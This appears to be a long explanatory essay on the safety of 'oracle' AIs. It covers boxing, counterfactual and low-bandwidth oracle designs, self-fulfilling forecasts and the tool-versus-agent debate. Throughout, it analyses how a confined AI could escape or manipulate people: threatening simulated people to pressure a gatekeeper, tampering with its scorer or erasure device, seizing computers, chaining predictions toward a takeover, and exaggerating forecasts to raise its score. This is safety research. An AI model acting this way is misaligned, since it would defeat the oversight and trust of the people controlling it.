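Another method was utility indifference, which Armstrong had devised in 2010 to make an AI disregard a chosen event. Designers could make an oracle indifferent to the explosives around its box, so that it had no reason to disarm them. Armstrong was more interested in making the oracle indifferent to how its answers affected people. It would then write each answer as if nobody would read it, and would gain nothing by trying to manipulate the reader. However, it would also have no reason to leave out something that might accidentally harm the reader. Armstrong later developed this idea into an oracle that earns reward only for unread answers.

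### Protecting humanity by proxy

Designers would most like an oracle to value human survival, but they would have to define "human" and "survival" for it. *Thinking Inside the Box* suggests using measurable quantities that correlate with survival and are much easier to specify, such as the Dow Jones share index or the number of people who cross certain streets in Tokyo. If everyone died, trading would stop and the streets would be empty, so an oracle told to keep these numbers normal would have a reason to keep people alive.

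The oracle would also have a reason to take control of the numbers. Armstrong and his co-authors hoped that it would find this harder than leaving people alone, especially if designers chose many measures. Faking a whole society's statistics is very difficult, whereas an undisturbed society produces them without any effort from the oracle.

They saw two problems with this. A superintelligence might find the faking easy after all, and preserve every measure while replacing all the people with simple machines that walked across Tokyo's streets and bought and sold shares. The measures might also freeze society in its current state. The Dow Jones stood at around 13,000 in 2012 and passed 40,000 in 2024. An oracle told in 2012 to keep it between 10,000 and 16,000 would have had to hold back twelve years of ordinary growth.

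Stricter limits make the oracle less useful, but wider ones would give it more room to do harm. Designers would also have to account for the effects of the oracle's advice, because a successful cancer drug would change share prices and eventually the number of people on the street. Armstrong returned to proxies of this kind in his later work on measuring how much an AI changes the world.

### People in the box, and the oracle itself

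Armstrong and his co-authors also asked whether an oracle could do wrong without affecting anything outside itself. If a government asked how the public would react to a new tax, the oracle might simulate people in detail to see what they do. Sufficiently detailed simulations may be conscious, in which case the oracle creates people to answer the question and ends their lives when it has finished. An oracle that tested a thousand versions of the tax on ten thousand simulated citizens each would do this ten million times, and some of the simulated people might suffer. Bostrom later called this kind of harm "mind crime" in *Superintelligence*.

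Confinement doesn't protect these simulated people, and it makes them harder for anyone else to notice. An oracle that wanted to get out could even pressure the gatekeeper by threatening to torture the simulated people. The operators could forbid detailed simulations of people, but they would need to say how much detail is too much, and there is no agreed test for consciousness they could use to decide.

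The oracle may also have interests of its own. Armstrong compared boxing to solitary confinement, and several other precautions would be cruel to a human prisoner. The operators would erase the oracle's memory after each answer, deceive it about whether its world was real and surround it with explosives. None of this wrongs the oracle if it is merely a machine, but if it can suffer, the operators would be doing these things to a being that had committed no crime.

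Motivational control might help, because designers who can choose what an oracle wants could make it content to stay in its box. But many people would object to breeding human servants who were happy to be locked up, and the same objection seems to apply to an oracle if it is conscious. Against this, the possible death of everyone outside could justify a great deal of harsh treatment. The ethics of confinement also matter for security, since a gatekeeper who comes to believe that the oracle is an innocent prisoner has a good moral reason to let it out.

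### A discouraging exercise

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that their search for ways to control an oracle had been "a generally discouraging exercise". They described the methods other than physical isolation as "variously insufficient, problematic, or even downright dangerous". Training by reward could be dangerous because it may teach an oracle to manipulate the people it serves.

They still recommended further study, because they thought the field had made little progress only for lack of people working on it, and a few good ideas might therefore help a lot. Armstrong suggested, for example, that such ideas might define space and time precisely enough for programmers to use. That now looks optimistic as a forecast of how AI would develop, because the companies building today's leading models rely on training, the method whose results he thought were hardest to check.

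The failures were still of some use. They could discourage people from assuming that control would be easy, and a list of dangerous approaches might slow down research heading towards one of them. The paper also argued that containing an oracle and getting accurate answers from it were "strictly simpler" than making a general AI safe, and that an oracle's designers had more tools. But "strictly simpler" may mean only slightly simpler, and Armstrong himself had made the same point about writing a safe utility function.

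The case for combining many imperfect tools depends on whether they fail independently. If three independent precautions each fail one time in ten, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. But a superintelligence that wanted to escape would look for a single move that defeated all three, such as persuading the person in charge of them. If it did not want to escape, the precautions would only have to deal with accidents, which they could handle much better. Even partly shaping its motives could therefore help more than adding another precaution. At the end of *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong was only guardedly hopeful, writing that the creation of superhuman AI "may turn out to be potentially survivable".

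## Oracles rewarded only when nobody reads the answer

In 2012 Armstrong suggested making an oracle indifferent to how its answers affected people. He turned this idea into a design in November 2017, in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, written with Xavier O'Rorke. The paper describes two oracles that Armstrong and O'Rorke thought would stay safe even if they were superintelligent. The counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. The low-bandwidth oracle takes into account that people will read its answer, but it can choose only from a short list they have drawn up. Both designs address the problem that an answer can change what it describes.

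### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose people ask an oracle whether a bank will survive the year. If no forecast is published, the bank has a 90% chance of surviving. But depositors trust the oracle so much that any published forecast is self-fulfilling. If the oracle announces that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it announces a 70% chance of survival, the chance becomes 70%.

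Armstrong called a prediction self-confirming if it comes true once it is widely known. In a LessWrong post, *Predicting perverse donors*, he imagined a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks the recipient to predict the gift. The donor then gives £1 less than predicted, so the only accurate prediction is zero and the recipient gets nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than predicted, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The original cheque doesn't affect either result. A predictor that learns from its errors would end up at one extreme or the other, depending on whether the donor gives £1 less or £1 more than predicted.

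A self-confirming prediction always exists if the outcome changes smoothly with the prediction and stays within a fixed range. Let *f*(*p*) be the probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast *p*. *f*(*p*) cannot be below *p* when *p* = 0 or above it when *p* = 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1. If the outcome jumps as the prediction changes, there may be no self-confirming prediction. For example, the generous donor could give nothing to anyone who asks for more than £1,999,999, and then no prediction would be accurate.

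Armstrong admitted that such donors are implausible. He thought that real self-confirming predictions mostly occur where events are finely balanced, as in politics. He worried more about predictions that give people new ideas. For example, the owner of a company with a yearly profit of $100,000 asks an AI to predict next year's profit, and it answers zero. The owner assumes that the AI has foreseen a disaster, closes the company and makes no profit. In a stranger example, the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. If you split the digits into numbers from 1 to 26 and replace them with letters, they spell SUPERINT. The owner reads this as a suggestion and builds a superintelligence, which earns exactly that profit. The AI could give this answer without having superintelligence as a goal, simply by working out that the number would come true.

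### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle writes its answer before anyone knows whether people will see it. A random device then hides the answer with some small probability, an event Armstrong called an erasure. If the device hides the answer, an automated system later sets the oracle's reward by comparing the answer with what happened. If people read the answer, the oracle gets no reward, however good the answer was.

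Call the erasure *E*, the answer *a* and the state of the world *W*. Let *R*(*a*, *W*) be the ordinary reward for accuracy, and let *I* be 1 if *E* happens and 0 if it does not. The oracle maximises the expected value of *R*′ = *I* × *R*(*a*, *W*), which is

E[*R*′] = P(*E*) × E[*R*(*a*, *W*) | *E*] + (1 − P(*E*)) × 0.

The second term is zero for every answer. A random device sets P(*E*), so the oracle's answer cannot change it, and P(*E*) scales every reward by the same amount. The oracle therefore maximizes E[*R*(*a*, *W*) | *E*], its expected accuracy in a world where nobody reads the answer. An unread answer cannot influence anyone, so the oracle can raise its reward only by predicting better, not by frightening depositors or persuading a guard to open the box. Utility indifference has a similar effect, since both methods make an AI plan as if one particular outcome of a random event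 were certain.

For the bank, let the reward be 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of survival and *y* is 1 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails. When the device hides the forecast, the expected score is 0.91 − (*p* − 0.9)², which is highest at *p* = 0.9. When the device shows the forecast and it fulfils itself, the expected score is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches a perfect 1 at both *p* = 0 and *p* = 1.

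| Forecast chance of survival | Expected score if published | Expected score if hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ("fails") | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 ("survives") | 1.00 | 0.90 |

An oracle scored on published forecasts can therefore get a perfect score either by saving the bank or by ruining it. Because the two score equally, a trivial further consideration could decide which it chooses. The counterfactual oracle answers 0.9. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, every figure in the last column is divided by 100, but 0.9 is still the best answer.

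### The low-bandwidth oracle

Restricting an oracle's output was already a precaution in 2012. In the 2017 design, the oracle may know that people will read its answer and that the answer will affect events, so its predictions can still be self-confirming. People limit the damage by choosing the possible answers beforehand, which prevents the oracle from composing a persuasive speech or hiding a coded message in a number.

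This protection depends heavily on the list. If the bank's depositors allow only "survives" and "fails", the oracle can still ruin the bank with one word. It would be better to list five rescue plans the bank's directors are willing to try, and reward the oracle if its chosen plan leaves the bank solvent after a year. It then doesn't matter how much the oracle influences events, because it is rewarded for the result people want and can achieve that result only through a plan they have already looked at.

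Both oracles also have to be episodic. In each episode, an oracle answers one question, receives its reward by the end of the episode and maximizes only that reward. Otherwise it could give a slightly worse answer now to get an easier question later.

People can build a long answer from short ones, but this brings back some of the danger. Suppose they need ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 options, and get five from each of two oracles. If they can check the first half before asking for the second, each oracle has to earn its own reward. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message that leads its readers to release them both. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommended questions that split into small parts people can verify one at a time.

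Armstrong later compared the designs in a small simulation. An oracle repeatedly named a number between −5 and 5 and then saw an outcome that depended partly on that number. Its penalty was the square of its error, except in a tiny region around 2.5, where the penalty was zero. Armstrong included this "cheat" to represent an answer that hacks the scoring system or tricks the humans.

One version ignored its own influence and predicted the average of past outcomes. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs it settled at 4, where its average penalty was 16, and in the rest it got stuck at −5 with a penalty of 9. It had performed better while it was still learning. So an oracle that ignores its effect on the world is not necessarily harmless, or even accurate. A low-bandwidth oracle that could only name the eleven whole numbers settled at −2 or −3, with a penalty of 1. When Armstrong allowed it 101 values, it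 learned to use only the cheat. For the counterfactual oracle, he replaced the answer with zero on a random tenth of turns and scored it only on those turns. It settled at 1, the correct average outcome when the published number is zero, and gained nothing from the cheat, which works only if the number 2.5 is published.

The low-bandwidth oracle was safe in this test because 2.5 is not a whole number. More generally, the design relies on dangerous answers being rare and on people being unlikely to list one by accident. If one possible answer in a billion is dangerous and people pick a thousand without regard to danger, the chance that they include a dangerous one is about one in a million. That chance is much higher if the answers that look most useful are also the most likely to do harm.

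### A contest for safe questions

These restrictions rule out most of what people would want to ask. In a 2019 LessWrong post called *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would get useful work out of either oracle without increasing the risk.

In Armstrong's own example, a funder chooses among a million AI safety projects. The low-bandwidth oracle names a team, the funder picks another at random, and the oracle is rewarded if people judge after a year that its team did better. Choosing among a million teams takes about 20 bits, so the list is fairly long for a low-bandwidth oracle. For the counterfactual oracle, the funder promises that if the device hides the answer, he will fund two random teams for a year and compare them. The oracle names the team it predicts will most consistently beat a random rival. That team has only a one in 500,000 chance of being one of the two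 funded, so this setup would suit an oracle that already predicts accurately more than one that has to learn from its results.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, suggested asking the counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on the AI Alignment Forum over some future period. If the device hid the answer, researchers would write their posts as usual and a program would measure how closely the prediction resembled them. If the device showed the answer, they would get the results of their own future work early. Another participant asked what would happen if a manipulative AI had written some of those future posts. Dai replied that the oracle could instead predict a private forum inside a research team.

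A contributor called cousin_it developed that worry into the most important objection of the contest. He had proposed asking an oracle to predict a useful message that people promised to write to their past selves a week later if the oracle stayed silent. But during that week, people may be consulting other oracles, which predict messages from a week further ahead, and so on. A message can then pass backwards from one prediction to the next. If a hostile AI takes over at the end of this chain, it can write the message that everyone earlier receives. This can happen even if each oracle only makes accurate predictions and none has the takeover as a goal.

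Dai pointed out that the hostile AI would have to be willing to accept a loss in its own world to gain control of a different one, where the erasure never happened. The participants also found a partial remedy, in which users stop consulting oracles for *N* days whenever the device hides the answer of an oracle that predicts *N* days ahead, and insurance compensates them for the interruption. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI that arises within those *N* days can still send its message back one step. The remedy also requires other people to pause their oracles for the same period.

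Armstrong announced the winners almost a year later, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Dai won the $350 prize for the counterfactual oracle and shared the $350 prize for the low-bandwidth oracle with another contributor, William_S. For the low-bandwidth oracle, Dai had proposed predicting crime and William_S had proposed criticising plans. Cousin_it got $150 for finding the bucket chain. Armstrong thought the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle were to have it tell people what they would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. This is useful but modest for a superintelligence, since it mostly saves time.

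### Supervised learning on random episodes

While working on his entries, Dai began to suspect that the counterfactual oracle was a familiar kind of supervised learning, and he made the case in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019). In supervised learning, a system produces an output, compares it with a correct answer (the label) and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. Dai argued that an "erasure" just means that the current episode has become a training episode, with the hidden answer as the output and what actually happened as the label.

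On this reading, safety comes from ordinary precautions. The oracle's output stays in a protected system until the label exists, to keep it from influencing the label. A simple program then measures the distance between the output and the label, so nobody who could be manipulated is involved. The oracle continues to learn while in use, so it can adapt as the world changes. Because the random choice comes after the answer, the oracle cannot behave well in training and differently in use. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described the same arrangement as "counterfactual oversight", with the oracle predicting what a human would have told it to do.

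Dai's translation makes the design look less exotic and much easier to build, because it removes the need for an explicit utility function, which nobody knows how to write into a modern AI. It also shows how much the design leaves out. Dai thought it misleading of Armstrong and O'Rorke to call their oracles "both safe and useful", because a perfectly accurate oracle might predict that a hostile government or AI will one day control its training labels, and answer in a way that benefits that controller. Training might also produce a system whose goal is something other than accuracy in the current episode, a problem researchers call inner alignment.

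Alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that the program that computes the score is a physical machine. An oracle optimising for a low recorded error could tamper with it, and one optimising for a low actual error could break out and change the event it was predicting. Dai first thought the risk small, but later came to doubt that supervised training rules out such tampering. He concluded that the oracle would have to minimise its true error while acting as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does, and he called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, would not select for tampering. That is a good reason to expect that training won't favour tampering, but a system that would tamper behaves identically to an honest one until its first opportunity, so training may not remove it either.

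### What hiding the answer cannot do

If the device hides one answer in a hundred, an oracle that answers 10,000 questions learns from only 100 of them, and its users lose those 100 answers. Hiding more answers would let the oracle learn faster but make it less useful. For questions about next year, the oracle must also wait a year to learn from each hidden answer.

In the LessWrong discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, Michaël Trazzi argued that giving zero reward for every answer people read would make matters worse, because a learning system may treat those zeros as evidence that its answers were bad. Dai suggested skipping the update when people read the answer, and Trazzi agreed that this would work. Trazzi also feared that an untrained oracle might happen to produce a message that persuades people to release it. Other participants thought the chance infinitesimal. For random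 letters they were surely right, since there are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty letters. But today's language models are trained on human writing and produce persuasive text easily, so the odds for random letters no longer settle whether the risk is negligible.

Counterfactual oracles can still make self-confirming predictions when several are in use. If ten banks each use one to predict the same market, and each independently hides one answer in a hundred, all ten answers are hidden together only once in 10²⁰ times. When one bank's forecast is hidden, the others have usually published theirs, so each oracle can learn to predict a market that the other oracles are moving. The banks could avoid this by sharing a single random draw, but competitors would have little reason to agree to hide their forecasts at the same time.

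The design also depends on the oracle being unable to predict or tamper with the erasure device. If the oracle could predict the device, it would know when people were going to read its answer. Every answer in those episodes would earn it zero, so it would have no reason to prefer a true answer to a false one. And if the ordinary reward is never negative, the oracle would benefit from having its answers hidden more often. Going from one hidden answer in a hundred to all of them would multiply its expected reward by a hundred. It cannot bring this about through its answers, but it could by breaking into the device.

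The design does nothing to stop the oracle from breaking into other computers, as SilentCal (2018), a LessWrong contributor, noted in *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*. The oracle is rewarded for an answer that would be accurate if unread, but the reward "puts no constraints on how it gets that answer". An oracle that needs more computing power to predict a bank's future has a reason to seize other people's computers, because a better prediction earns more reward when nobody reads it. SilentCal proposed building an oracle that is certain its actions have no effects at all. If it accidentally took over a network of computers, it would have to attribute the results to something else. SilentCal labelled the idea "likely wrong" and admitted that it would fail for a system that tries things at random and repeats what works. The counterfactual oracle therefore still needs a box, although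 it has no motive to escape by persuasion, which Armstrong had considered the most dangerous route.

### Research on performative prediction

Researchers in machine learning now call a forecast performative if it changes what it forecasts. The term comes from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) traces the concern about oracles to Armstrong and O'Rorke. Most research on performative forecasts deals with everyday systems. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a family that buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success. According to *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), refusing someone a loan may make their bankruptcy more likely. That paper is about detecting such effects by intervention, and a counterfactual oracle's random erasures would provide a similar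 test. If banks failed more often after published forecasts than after hidden ones, publishing the forecasts would be doing harm.

The most direct study of an oracle's incentives is Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting what it believes, if the forecast has no effect on the outcome. They proved that when forecasts do affect outcomes, the forecast that scores best is, under fairly mild assumptions, almost never one that is true after publication.

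Their example is a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability *p* of a run on a bank, after which the actual probability is *f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9). Only forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 match the resulting probability exactly. Under the scoring rule from the earlier bank example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected score of 0.91. Announcing that a run is certain raises its actual probability to 0.946 and has the highest expected score, also 0.946. An AI that maximised its score would therefore exaggerate the risk of a run and make one very likely, even though it could have published an accurate forecast of 0.1 and left the bank fairly safe.

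For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, but these rules penalise errors at some probabilities vastly more heavily than at others. No proper scoring rule can achieve this closeness with three or more outcomes. They also considered training that moves each forecast towards the last observed result, without trying to influence that result. This leads to honest forecasts, but in the bank example a first guess of 0.5 drifts down to 0.1 and a first guess of 0.7 drifts up to 0.9. What happens to the bank therefore depends on where training happened to start, even though the AI isn't trying to cause a run.

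Another approach is to forecast the result of each possible response separately. If infections rise only when a government does nothing, a plain forecast of rising infections will prompt action and so prove false. "Infections will rise if you do nothing and not if you act" stays true whatever the government does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls such a target forecast-invariant. A conditional forecast applies directly to the choice its readers have to make, unlike the counterfactual oracle's answer.

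But conditional forecasts create a new incentive to lie. Hudson describes a case in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The second action is worse, but its result is easier to predict. Under a logarithmic score, an honest oracle leads the user to choose the first action and gets an expected score of −0.69. If the oracle claims that the first action succeeds only a fifth of the time, the user chooses the second and the oracle's expected score rises to −0.56. Hudson's solution is to ask two oracles and reward each with its own score minus the other's. An easier prediction then helps both equally, so the gain cancels out. Hudson proved that both oracles will forecast honestly for the best action if they know the true probabilities and care only about their scores, and experiments in a toy environment supported this. Two oracles that also wanted to get out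 of their boxes could still cooperate to do so.

Researchers on "Scientist AI", a programme to build AIs that predict but never act, had taken up the counterfactual oracle in the form of counterfactual questions. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the oracle's answer "describes the wrong world", because it gives the probability if nobody reads it, and somebody has. In the first bank example this does no harm, because publishing 0.9 happens to make 0.9 true. In the newspaper's case, suppose the chance of a run is 0.2 if no forecast appears. A counterfactual oracle reports 0.2, which reassures some depositors, and the actual chance falls to about 0.16. If depositors reacted differently, the oracle could greatly understate the risk.

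How much this matters depends on the question. A doctor who asks how likely a patient is to fall ill wants to know what would happen without treatment, so that she can try to prevent the illness. But a depositor deciding whether to withdraw her savings needs to know what will happen after everyone else has seen the same forecast.

Heitzig accepts that answers will influence people and tries instead to stop the oracle from choosing among several self-confirming ones. His oracle reports a set of probabilities. It starts with the probability that would follow if it declined to answer, then works out what the probability would be if it reported that figure and adds the result to the set. It repeats this for every part of the growing set until nothing new appears. For the first bank, the result is just 0.9. For the newspaper's bank, it is the range from 0.1 to 0.2 if readers react to ranges in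 a suitably regular way. The rule fixes the answer, so the oracle has no discretion. But to apply the rule, the oracle must estimate how people would react to every answer it might give, which is the same knowledge a manipulative oracle would need. Armstrong and O'Rorke's version doesn't need these estimates, because its oracle only has to predict what happens when nobody reads its answer.

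## Whether an oracle is safer than an agent

Armstrong's precautions and reward schemes are worthwhile only if an oracle is safer to build than an agent, meaning an AI that carries out its own plans. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* he argued that a safe oracle is "strictly easier" to make than a safe agent. At the least, it should be no harder, since anyone who had a safe agent could presumably tell it to stay where it was and answer questions. Armstrong thought a safe oracle would be far easier to make, because people who disagree about almost everything could still agree on what a safe oracle is.

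### What opposed groups could agree on

Armstrong listed libertarians, communists, Kantians, religious groups and neo-Nazis, among others. Each group would call an agent safe only if it shared most of that group's values, so each would build a different agent. But they would all want the same oracle, one that stayed in its box and answered accurately. He wrote that "the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant" to a safe oracle.

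He then used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a description, to estimate how much easier the oracle would be. Describing the values of any of these groups would take a very long program, and an oracle's builders can leave those values out. Armstrong concluded that a safe general AI was "many orders of magnitude harder", though he told readers not to take the argument too literally.

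People with opposing values may agree that an oracle should be accurate but disagree about what it should report. Suppose a libertarian and a communist both ask what a new land tax would do. The tax would have millions of effects, and the oracle has to choose which ones to report. The libertarian may care most about what owners can still do with their land, and the communist about who ends up owning it. Each might find an answer meant for the other misleading, even if it were accurate. This problem wouldn't arise if they asked for the prime factors of a large number. Armstrong's argument therefore works best for the narrow questions that he and his co-authors recommended in 2012.

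The length of a description is also a poor guide to how hard something is to build. Fermat's last theorem fits on one line, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. A language model consists of billions of numbers, but engineers obtain them by training rather than by writing them down. Designers don't guess descriptions at random. If they did, length would matter enormously, because a description 100 bits longer is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times less likely to come up by chance. A machine can learn about human values from human writing, just as it can learn what "stay in the box" means, but getting it to act on either is harder.

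Armstrong's claim is compatible with his doubts about writing a safe utility function for an oracle if the claim is about behaviour and the doubts are about motives. An oracle's builders can briefly describe how it should behave, but they must also give it a motive to behave that way when it could do otherwise.

The better argument for oracles is probably that people get a chance to catch mistakes. If an oracle is wrong about which compounds are poisonous, a chemist may notice when she reads its answer. An agent that makes the same mistake may already have mixed the compounds. This advantage holds however long anyone's values take to describe, but only if the chemist is able to judge the answer.

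### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky, the charity evaluator who had discussed oracles with Jaan Tallinn a year earlier, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of Yudkowsky's organisation. His second objection, which a LessWrong member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver free to ignore it.

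Karnofsky described an agent as a program that calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then takes that action. A tool makes the same calculation but displays the result, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives. The display step doesn't maximise anything, so the program has no incentive to deceive its user. He complained that the 2012 oracle paper assumed an oracle was an agent trapped in a box. His complaint was largely fair, since most of the paper's precautions guard against a machine that pursues goals.

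The LessWrong post *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, while anyone using a tool would read the plan and reject it.

Yudkowsky's June 2012 reply, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, began with a program Karnofsky had once sketched, which went through every possible action and scored each one. No computer can do that for an open-ended problem. Even for the Rubik's Cube, researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Yudkowsky argued that to beat human solutions, a machine would have to do original research of this kind and write its own code. A powerful tool would therefore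 contain a process that plans and makes choices, even if its last step was only to display the result.

He didn't think the display step was simple either. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. You need a summary, and the program needs a standard for choosing one. If the standard is how closely your beliefs match the facts, the program will pick its words for their effect on you. If the standard is how well things turn out, it may do best by telling you something false.

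The program also needs information about what people value. In Yudkowsky's example, a plan would free up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. Without the information that people value music, a machine might leave this effect out, and it would never finish if it tried to list every effect. The land tax raises the same problem, so this objection counts against Armstrong's argument from agreement as well as Karnofsky's tool.

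Yudkowsky concluded that a team building a safe tool would need nearly the same skills as one building a safe agent. But he evidently also wrote a short comment under Karnofsky's essay, saying that he did not "mean to completely deny the existence of a safety differential".

Karnofsky answered with a procedure, using the idealised agent AIXI as a test case. A program would work out AIXI's best policy, print it and answer questions about it, using fixed methods that did not maximise anything. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI has no plan in human terms to print. It only predicts its own inputs, by combining a vast number of programs that may each represent the world in any way.

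Karnofsky replied that drivers couldn't follow Google Maps' calculations either, yet its developers had given it a display that drivers understood. He expected developers to make AI safe faster by testing and revising it than by proving theorems before running anything. Yudkowsky doubted that a powerful AI would resemble ordinary software. The program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be very hard to find out why it recommended a film.

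Both men were partly right about what came next. Engineers built language models by testing and revising them, as Karnofsky expected. The models can explain their answers in ordinary language, although nobody has solved Yudkowsky's formal problems. But Karnofsky's safety argument depended on a display step that maximised nothing. A language model learns to explain itself from human writing and then, usually, from training that rewards answers people approve of, so its explanations can be clear and persuasive without accurately describing how it reached its answer.

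If a programmer can replace "do it" with "display it", as in Karnofsky's distinction, another programmer can change it back. A systems administrator commented on Karnofsky's essay that he did this routinely. He would write a program to answer a question, and once it answered reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible.

### Bostrom's comparison

In their exchange, Yudkowsky mentioned that Bostrom looked "much more favorably" on oracles than he did. Bostrom set out his view two years later in *Superintelligence*, where he compared four kinds of machine.

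| Type | What it does | Can people box it? | A main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Yes | It gives its operator great power and little protection from foolish choices |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for another | Partly | It also has to understand what the operator really wants |
| Sovereign | Pursues broad goals without waiting for orders | No | Its builders have to get its goals right the first time |
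| Tool | Works like ordinary software, with no goals by design | Depends on how it works | Its search for solutions may find a dangerous one, or turn into planning |

Bostrom found oracles attractive because builders can use both capability control and motivational control on them, whereas with a sovereign they have to rely almost entirely on its motives. But he did not rank the oracle as safest overall, because its operator might be corrupt or unwise. A sovereign with good goals would no longer take orders, so it could be built to resist such an operator. He thought the safest choice might depend on the circumstances.

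Bostrom was more sceptical of tools. He described an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search produced a circuit that worked as a radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby computers. This met the researchers' test in a way they had not imagined, and a far more powerful search could find a dangerous solution in the same way. Bostrom suggested that if planning was likely to emerge inside such a system anyway, it might be better to build an agent on purpose, so that its builders could at least see its goals.

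That doesn't follow for every tool. An evolved circuit did no harm on a laboratory bench, and people can inspect many solutions before using them. His warning applies most to solutions that nobody can understand well enough to inspect, which are the ones people would most want from a superintelligence.

### Owners and rivals

Armstrong acknowledged early in his chapter that owners could use an oracle in selfish or destructive ways, but he spent the rest of it on the danger from the oracle itself. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, lists misuse among the problems with oracles and notes that it can happen even if the box works perfectly. The argument from agreement makes this problem worse, because if Hitler and Gandhi would want the same oracle, it will work as well for Hitler as for Gandhi.

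Restricting who may ask questions, as Bostrom proposed in 2005, is a partial answer to misuse. It's unclear that the risk of misuse makes agents safer than oracles. An obedient agent would serve a bad owner faster than an oracle could, because the owner would not have to carry out the plans himself. An agent would be an improvement only if it had good values and refused bad orders, and building one would require solving the problem that Armstrong hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

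Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher on AI risk, raised a different complaint in a LessWrong discussion. Another participant had claimed that everyone who did useful work on oracles knew it would be disastrous for several organisations to have one for long, and that the real question was whether a group with the only oracle could use it to save the world within, for example, six months. Sotala answered that the papers didn't say so. He said that four of them, including the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, discussed only whether containment was feasible. A reader could conclude that a contained oracle would be enough for a good outcome.

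The other participant replied that researchers avoided the subject in public because it would sound as though they were asking to run the world. That may explain the omission, but it doesn't help readers decide whether oracles are a good plan. Sotala thought competition was a much more compelling argument against relying on oracles than the usual argument that nobody can box a superintelligence.

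A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the risk from other projects could matter. Suppose a team has a 30% chance of building a safe oracle, or a 10% chance of building a safe agent that would then prevent anyone else from causing a disaster. If a safe oracle leaves a 50% chance that somebody else later builds a disastrous agent, the oracle project ends well 15% of the time and is the better choice. If that later risk is 80%, the oracle project ends well only 6% of the time and is the worse choice, even though the oracle itself is just as likely to be safe. The two choices are equal when the later risk is two-thirds.

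A good oracle could lower that later risk by helping people design a safe agent or better defences. But Armstrong gave a reason to expect the risk to be high. He wrote that he worked on oracles instead of trying to stop AI research because people were unlikely to convince the world to back off. If so, they are also unlikely to convince it to build only oracles.

Karnofsky answered the version of this objection in which people race for power. He argued that someone reckless enough to release an untested agent would also ignore any theory of how to make agents friendly, because using it would slow them down. He therefore saw the remedy as security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. A commenter on his essay compared relying on restraint to a gentleman's agreement, and imagined a student in 2080 who could build a dangerous agent in a week with $200 worth of computing power.

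In practice, the move to agents began long before that and did not require unusual recklessness. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2012 that most software acts without asking. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a trading program buys shares within microseconds, because waiting for a person would be slow or expensive. Gwern predicted that AIs limited to advising people would be less intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than autonomous ones. When *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* appeared on the EA Forum in April 2023, the leading language models mostly answered questions, so Karnofsky's forecast still seemed plausible. Since then the companies have put much of their effort into agents, because customers will pay for finished work and a company that sells only advice leaves that market to its rivals.

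### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative to building agents, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system is meant to help human scientists, check the actions that agents propose, and help researchers find out how to build a superintelligence safely.

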